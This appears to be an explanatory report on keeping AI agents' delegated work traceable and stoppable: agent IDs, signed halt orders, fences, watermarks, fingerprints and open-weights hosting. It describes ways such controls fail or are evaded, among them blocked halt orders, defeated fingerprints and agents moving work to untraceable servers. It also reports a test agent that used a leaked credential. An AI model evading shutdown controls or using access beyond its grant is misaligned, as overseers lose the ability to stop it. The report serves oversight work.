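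A false alarm can also halt the wrong agent. *Optional Traps* (2026) reports tests in which researchers planted fake credentials and revoked the access of any agent that used one. In one test, the system caught three attacking agents the first time they used a fake credential and refused their next 58 requests, while other agents kept their access. In another, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but chose to use a "leaked" one it had found, and it lost its access too. Each agent had its own signed identity, so the mistake affected only that agent.

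### Forged halt orders

If providers obey halt orders quickly, a competitor could try to stop the manufacturer's work by sending a fake one. Under VERA, the organisation that made a hand-over must sign the order revoking it. Recipients must already have that organisation's public key, and they reject orders from anyone else. A signed log also lets them detect if someone has replaced the log with an older version that lacks a revocation they have already seen.

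Signing a stop order doesn't ensure that it arrives. Liu, Yu and Jiang's design doesn't cover delayed or suppressed notices, so an attacker who controls part of the network could keep an agent running by blocking the order. Heartbeats remove the need for a stop order, but an attacker who blocks them can halt legitimate work without forging anything.

A thief with the company's signing key could also send valid halt orders. Providers could reduce the damage by pausing a long job for a few minutes before deleting its results, where their systems allow this, and by asking a second contact at the company to confirm the order. The model would stop computing immediately, and the company could resume the work if the order was false.

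### Proving that the work has ended

After sending its orders, the company wants to know whether anything is still running. Delegated work can run even after the agent itself appears to have stopped. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But another company's queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and a worker there later acts on it.

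Asking each company whether it has finished may not be enough either. One company could report an empty queue just before sending a message, and the next could report an empty queue just before receiving it. Both reports would be true, but the work would still be in transit.

Zhu and Wang's procedure closes this gap in several steps. The issuer first stops granting permissions that depend on the stopped agent. Each provider then installs a "fence", a rule that rejects any further action under the old permission at the point where the action would take effect. The provider also accounts for everything it accepted before the fence was in place. Finally, a coordinator compares the messages each party sent with those the others received, and every message must have a known outcome.

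The procedure has three possible results: the work has ended, the work is still active, or the evidence is insufficient. If a provider doesn't answer, the evidence is insufficient, however long the company waits. A provider can't help show that the work has ended if it offers no way to check a job, no way to block further actions, no reliable expiry time and no final receipt.

In Zhu and Wang's software tests, an action scheduled before the shutdown still went through in two runs where the system only sent a cancellation and in one where it only withdrew the permission. With a fence added, the system rejected the action, even after a restart. The tests used simulated services, so they support the logic of the procedure but don't show whether real providers could run it.

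Liu, Yu and Zhang reached a similar conclusion about what counts as confirmation. They compared three rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. Treating a stored notice as completion gave the wrong answer in seven cases. Requiring receipts from every gateway still gave five wrong answers, because some actions had taken effect anyway or nobody had finished checking. The full rule, which also required evidence that no forbidden action had occurred, gave no wrong answers. The researchers designed both the cases and the rule, so this was a check of their software rather than an independent test.

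For job 3, a useful confirmation from the provider would list every request it accepted under the sub-agent's token, when the model stopped working on each, and when the provider's machines began refusing new requests. The company could check this against the sub-agent's own records, and would have to keep looking for any filing that the provider couldn't account for.

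## What can be traced when the recruited model has open weights?

In job 4 of the noon example, the battery agent rented a server, copied an open-weights model onto it and had the model start drafting letters to suppliers. The program that feeds the model its list of suppliers also runs on the server, so it keeps running after the engineer ends the agent's process. There is no provider to store an agent ID, check a token or carry out a halt order.

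Although anyone can download an open-weights model, its work may still be traceable, depending on where the particular copy is running. Chan and colleagues distinguish systems that a deployer runs from "decentralized" ones that people run for themselves, on their own or rented hardware. For shutdown, it also matters whether the hardware is rented or owned, because a company that rents out machines can switch them off.

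### A hosting company, a rented server or a machine in the office

Many companies download open-weights models and sell access to them through an API, with accounts, keys and bills. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that businesses often use open-weights models this way. If the battery agent had sent its letters to such a company, job 4 would have been much like job 1. The company would have a record of the account and the requests, could store an agent ID with them, and could stop the model.

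Finding the right company might take longer, though. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, counts 19 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a model) for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weights model from OpenAI. The companies include Groq, Cloudflare, Amazon and Google. OpenAI can't stop a copy that runs on Groq's machines. Prices, speed and reliability differ between hosts, according to Li and colleagues, so an agent that looks for the best offer each time could spread its work over several of them in one afternoon.

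A company that rents out a server knows who pays for it, which machine they are using and when it started. It normally doesn't see the prompts or know which model is running, and those details are lost unless the software on the server logs them. Either the rental company or its customer can switch the server off. If the battery agent used the manufacturer's cloud account, the engineer can check the list of running machines for one that started that morning. If the agent opened a new account with a company credit card, the manufacturer may not find out until the card statement arrives.

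Suppose the agent had copied the model onto a workstation in the manufacturer's office. No outside company would have a record of the letters. The website that supplied the model might have logged the download, but not whether anybody ran the model afterwards. The manufacturer's staff could still find the program and stop it. If the workstation belonged to a stranger, or the agent had broken into it, the only person able to stop the program might not want to, or might not know about it.

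| Where the model runs | What record exists | Who has the record | Who could stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a hosting company's machines | Account, requests and charges | The hosting company | The hosting company |
| On a rented server | Payer, machine and running times; prompts only if the server's software logs them | The rental company, and the customer for any logs | The rental company or the customer |
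| On hardware that the user or agent controls | Only what the software there logs | Whoever controls the machine | Whoever controls the machine |

An organisation that runs a model privately can still keep records of its use. *Thomson* (2026) describes an organisation whose own system for running models had served more than 40 million requests since April. Such a system is in effect an internal provider, so it could require an ID from every agent that used it and cancel an agent's jobs when someone shut the agent down.

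### Who would issue the ID, and who would check it?

In Chan and colleagues' design, a deployer issues the ID and a service receives it. People who run a model on their own hardware are their own deployers. They could create a signing key and issue their model an ID, but the signatures would prove only that the same key signed different messages, not whose key it was. They could also create a thousand more keys in a few seconds.

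An open-weight model running on a private machine also has no provider to check the ID and refuse requests without one. The model processes whatever text the program around it supplies. A developer could build an ID check into that program, but the machine's owner could remove it.

A hash of the weights would identify the model but not the particular copy running, because every copy has the same hash. Otsuka and colleagues treat two deployments of the same weights as one identity at the level of the model. They add that nobody can enforce a unique identity for each running copy without tying it to hardware, because anyone can copy the weights and run many copies at once. A model card, the developer's published description of a model, also offers no cryptographic guarantee that a running model is the one it describes.

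Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic issuing service for such people, modelled on Let's Encrypt. It would work with the software these people already use to run models, such as the `transformers` library. A user could then request an ID and attach it to the agent's requests. Chan and colleagues leave the practical details to later work.

One of those details looks difficult. Let's Encrypt issues a website certificate only after the applicant shows control of the site's domain name, which is unique and can be looked up by anyone. A privately run agent has no equivalent of a domain name. The service could check that the applicant has a particular private key, but any applicant could easily arrange that. It could ask for a name and a payment, which would make the ID more informative but the process less automatic.

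The larger weakness is that the service helps only people who want an ID, and someone who wanted to hide what a model was doing would not request one. Suppose the battery agent's software had requested an ID for the letter-writing model, linked to the agent's own ID, `8f41c2`. At 12:01 the manufacturer could have searched the service's records for `8f41c2` and learned that the model existed, though perhaps not where it was running. The service could then have withdrawn the model's ID, but the model could have kept writing letters without it.

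### What the output reveals about the model

Even if nobody labels the model, its output may contain a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words. In the most common kind, before the software picks each word or word fragment, it uses a secret key to split the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list and makes the green ones slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green words and find more than chance would produce.

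A company that serves a model through an API can add a watermark pattern to the text as the model writes. Someone who runs an open-weights model can leave that step out. Developers have therefore tried to train the pattern into the weights by teaching a copy of the model to imitate watermarked text. The copy then writes watermarked text even when run with ordinary software.

Ordinary modifications can erase much of a model's watermark. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, tested this mainly on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. When they set their detector to wrongly flag 1% of texts without a watermark, it recognised about 98% of the watermarked model's texts. After they fine-tuned the model on mathematics or German, without trying to remove the watermark, the detector recognised only 15–25%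 of its texts in that subject or language, and 28–40% of its other texts.

Merging is a further threat. It combines the parameters of two or more models to join their skills, and people have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. Scharff and colleagues tried to make a watermark that would survive it by simulating a merge at every step of training:

θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

Here θ is the parameters of the model in training, θ₀ is those of the original model without a watermark, and α is the randomly chosen proportion in which the two are mixed. The training software measures how far the text of the merged model, θ_M, is from watermarked text, and adjusts θ to reduce the difference. The model therefore learns a pattern that persists when someone mixes its parameters with unwatermarked ones. After merging, the detection rate was on average 25 percentage points higher than with other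 methods, and up to 51 points higher with one way of merging.

To fingerprint a model, the developer usually trains it to give an unusual answer to a secret question, and later puts the question to a suspicious service to see whether it is running that model. How well a fingerprint survives changes to the model depends on its design. In the tests for *KinGuard* (2026), fine-tuning erased one older fingerprint and made another unreliable, while KinGuard's own fingerprint still worked nearly 100% of the time after the model was merged with another. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its fingerprints survived fine-tuning, and that they still worked after quantization, which compresses a model by storing its parameters less precisely.

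Other fingerprints come from the weights themselves. The method in *SELF* (2025) could still recognise a Llama 2 model after fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's performance, but the investigator needs a copy of the suspect model's weights.

All these results come from the fingerprints' designers, and mostly concern modifications that weren't aimed at the particular design. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that a determined host could get past all ten schemes they studied while keeping the model useful.

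Even a perfect fingerprint would not help the engineer much, because every copy of the model gives the same answer. If a supplier checked one of the battery agent's letters for a watermark, it might learn which open-weights model wrote the letter, but anyone could have downloaded that model. An investigator can use a secret question only after finding a running copy that accepts questions from outside, and the server in job 4 doesn't accept them. Fingerprints and watermarks were designed to show where a model or a text came from, and they meet none of the four tests for stopping an agent's work. At most, they can rule out a suspect, for example if the letter contains the watermark of a model that the manufacturer's agents never used.

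### Tracing the machine through whoever pays for it

A cloud company can connect a server to the person paying for it, even though it can't see what the model is writing. Cloud companies could verify customers' identities before renting out AI chips, as banks have to before opening an account.

For job 4, the manufacturer could use this record by asking the rental company which machines were running in its name and having the right one switched off. Switching a machine off stops everything on it, including any approved work, but it doesn't rely on the model or the program around it to stop the work. It is also good evidence that the drafting has ended on that machine, though the drafting could continue on a second server if the agent copied the model to one before noon.

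The customer check doesn't identify the agent, so a manufacturer with 50 rented servers would still have to work out which one the battery agent had started. Hadfield and colleagues list renting AI chips among the activities for which an agent might have to show an ID and further information. The rental company could then store `8f41c2` in its record of the server. When the manufacturer reported at 12:01 that `8f41c2` had stopped, the rental company could switch off that server and leave the other 49 running.

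Of the available substitutes, this one comes closest to giving job 4 what a cooperative provider gives job 1. Like other identity checks, it can be evaded by someone who rents a server with a stolen card or through a front company, and the owners of the poorly monitored machines that worry Hadfield and colleagues are the least likely to check. It also doesn't cover people who already own suitable hardware, since nobody checks their identity.

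### Tying a credential to one machine

Otsuka and colleagues consider a link to hardware necessary, and attested hardware could supply it. If a server's security chip holds the signing key for the letter-writing program, someone who copies the weights and the program to another machine can't copy the key. A request signed with that key must have come from the first server, and an attestation can show what software was running there.

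This makes attribution stronger if each running copy has its own key and someone has recorded which agent started it. It doesn't help anyone find a machine they don't know about.

Attestation could help halt the work if the attested software contained a way to stop the model. For example, the program on the server might require regular heartbeats from the battery agent, as in Deochake's design, and shut the model down when they stopped. The manufacturer could allow its agents to recruit only models that ran inside such a program, and use attestation to check that they did. The letters would then have stopped shortly after noon without any message to the rental company.

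But all this depends on the choices of whoever sets up the machine, because published weights run equally well on a computer without attestation. A company has more control if it keeps its weights private, since it can then encrypt them and release the decryption key only to attested machines.

### Asking for an ID when the model tries to act

The program in job 4 needs an email account to send its letters. It would also need a bank account to pay a deposit and a phone line to call a supplier. The companies that run these services can require an ID even if they don't know where the model is running.

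Chan and colleagues want IDs mainly for payments and contact with people. They first suggest that plugins, the software that connects AI systems to a service, require an ID. But anyone can write a plugin that doesn't require one, so they conclude that the service itself may have to impose the restriction. Hadfield and colleagues would also require IDs for opening a bank account and synthesising biological materials. They compare this to the rules for people, who need identification to open an account but not to pay in cash.

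If the email company had stored `8f41c2` with the program's login, it could have blocked the program's messages at 12:01. The server would have kept drafting letters, but the suppliers would have received no more of them. The manufacturer would also have had a list of the letters already sent. Blocking messages this way may be enough when the harm comes from the action rather than from the computing, but it doesn't help when the work can be done without an outside service, such as analysing stolen files.

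An agent may also find a service that doesn't check its customers' identities. Hadfield and colleagues worry that agents shut out of ordinary finance could turn to cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. Extending customer checks to the whole economy would be onerous, so they suggest that AI companies fine-tune their agents to avoid cryptocurrencies unless a human explicitly tells them otherwise.

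That safeguard would be much weaker in an open-weights model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, notes that people who have a model's weights can often easily reverse its training to refuse requests. The other usual safeguards, monitoring and banning users, require control over access to the model, which the developer gives up by publishing the weights.

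The substitutes compare as follows on the four tests:

| Substitute | Find the job | Attribute it to the agent | Halt it | Confirm that it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint or watermark | No | No; identifies only the model | No | No |
| Customer check by a rental company | Yes, if someone asks the right company | Only to the payer, unless the rental record includes an agent ID | Yes, by switching off the machine | Yes, for that machine |
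| Attested hardware | No | Yes, if each copy has its own key and someone recorded which agent started it | Only if the attested software has a way to stop | Only if that software reports it |
| ID required for an action | Only the action, and only when the model tries it | Yes, if the ID is signed and the service stores it | Blocks the action but not the model | No |

### How far open-weights models trail closed ones

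Measurements from 2026 put open-weights models between four and ten months behind closed ones. If the gap were much larger, little valuable work could move to private machines.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. In May it calculated that the best open-weights models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found a slightly larger gap when it assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weights model at the time, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

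*How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were roughly four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This may be because developers train their models on the public questions or very similar ones. If so, the private tests are a better guide to how a model would handle unfamiliar work.

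Several groups have measured hacking skills separately. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the gap had broadly held while both sides had improved. On three simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, matched a closed model from June.

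These comparisons involve the largest open-weights models, which few people can run at home. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) describes limited graphics processor memory as a key barrier to running capable models privately, especially for organisations that must answer many requests at once. Smaller models are only somewhat further behind. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier.

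### Do open weights make identifiers pointless?

A sceptic can argue from these figures that identifiers will catch only work that somebody has chosen to leave traceable. Agents often recruit other models for simple tasks, such as summarising a document or drafting a letter, and a model that is a few months old can do many of them well enough. Somebody who wanted to avoid providers' records could use an open-weight model, and the only drawback would be that it is a few months behind the newest models.

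Some work is already moving to open-weights models because they are cheaper. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two both open-weights models. The organisation in *Thomson* saved a further 19.7% on GLM-5.2 by running it privately instead of paying outside providers. An agent told to keep costs down might therefore choose an open-weights model on a rented server without intending to hide.

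Supporters of identifiers can reply that most people who use open-weights models use them through a hosting company, which can record an ID just as OpenAI or Anthropic could. Nobody seems to have measured this share directly, but several figures support the claim.

The investor Tunguz reports that open-weights models accounted for 69.1% of the text OpenRouter's customers processed with models it could classify as open or closed. All of this went through hosting companies, because OpenRouter passes requests on to providers. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* quotes two large hosts on their own traffic. Together AI says its traffic grew in nine months from about 30 billion tokens of text a month to more than 400 trillion, and Fireworks says it processes more than 40 trillion a day. The private system in *Thomson* had processed 370 billion tokens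 since April, less than 1% of what Fireworks reports for a single day. That system belongs to one organisation, so it gives only a rough sense of the scale of private use.

Constellation Research expects companies to adopt open-weights models faster than they learn to run them. The models are also used less than the interest in them suggests. SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers in May 2026 and found that open models had higher adoption than closed ones (79% vs. 71%) but reached production less often (51% vs. 63%).

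None of these figures shows how much open models are used on private machines. Hosting companies can count the text that passes through their own machines, but nobody can count what runs on private ones, for the same reason that nobody can trace it. The survey asked about open models in general, so it doesn't show where they ran.

The evidence therefore supports identifiers for companies like the manufacturer, whose agents mostly use whatever service is convenient and whose staff want to find the work. It supports the sceptic wherever a person or an agent is trying to hide, and hiding will get easier as small models improve. If hosting companies asked for so much information that honest customers found it a nuisance, some would move to their own servers, where their work would be hard to trace. Customers have much less reason to leave a host that asks only for an opaque agent ID.
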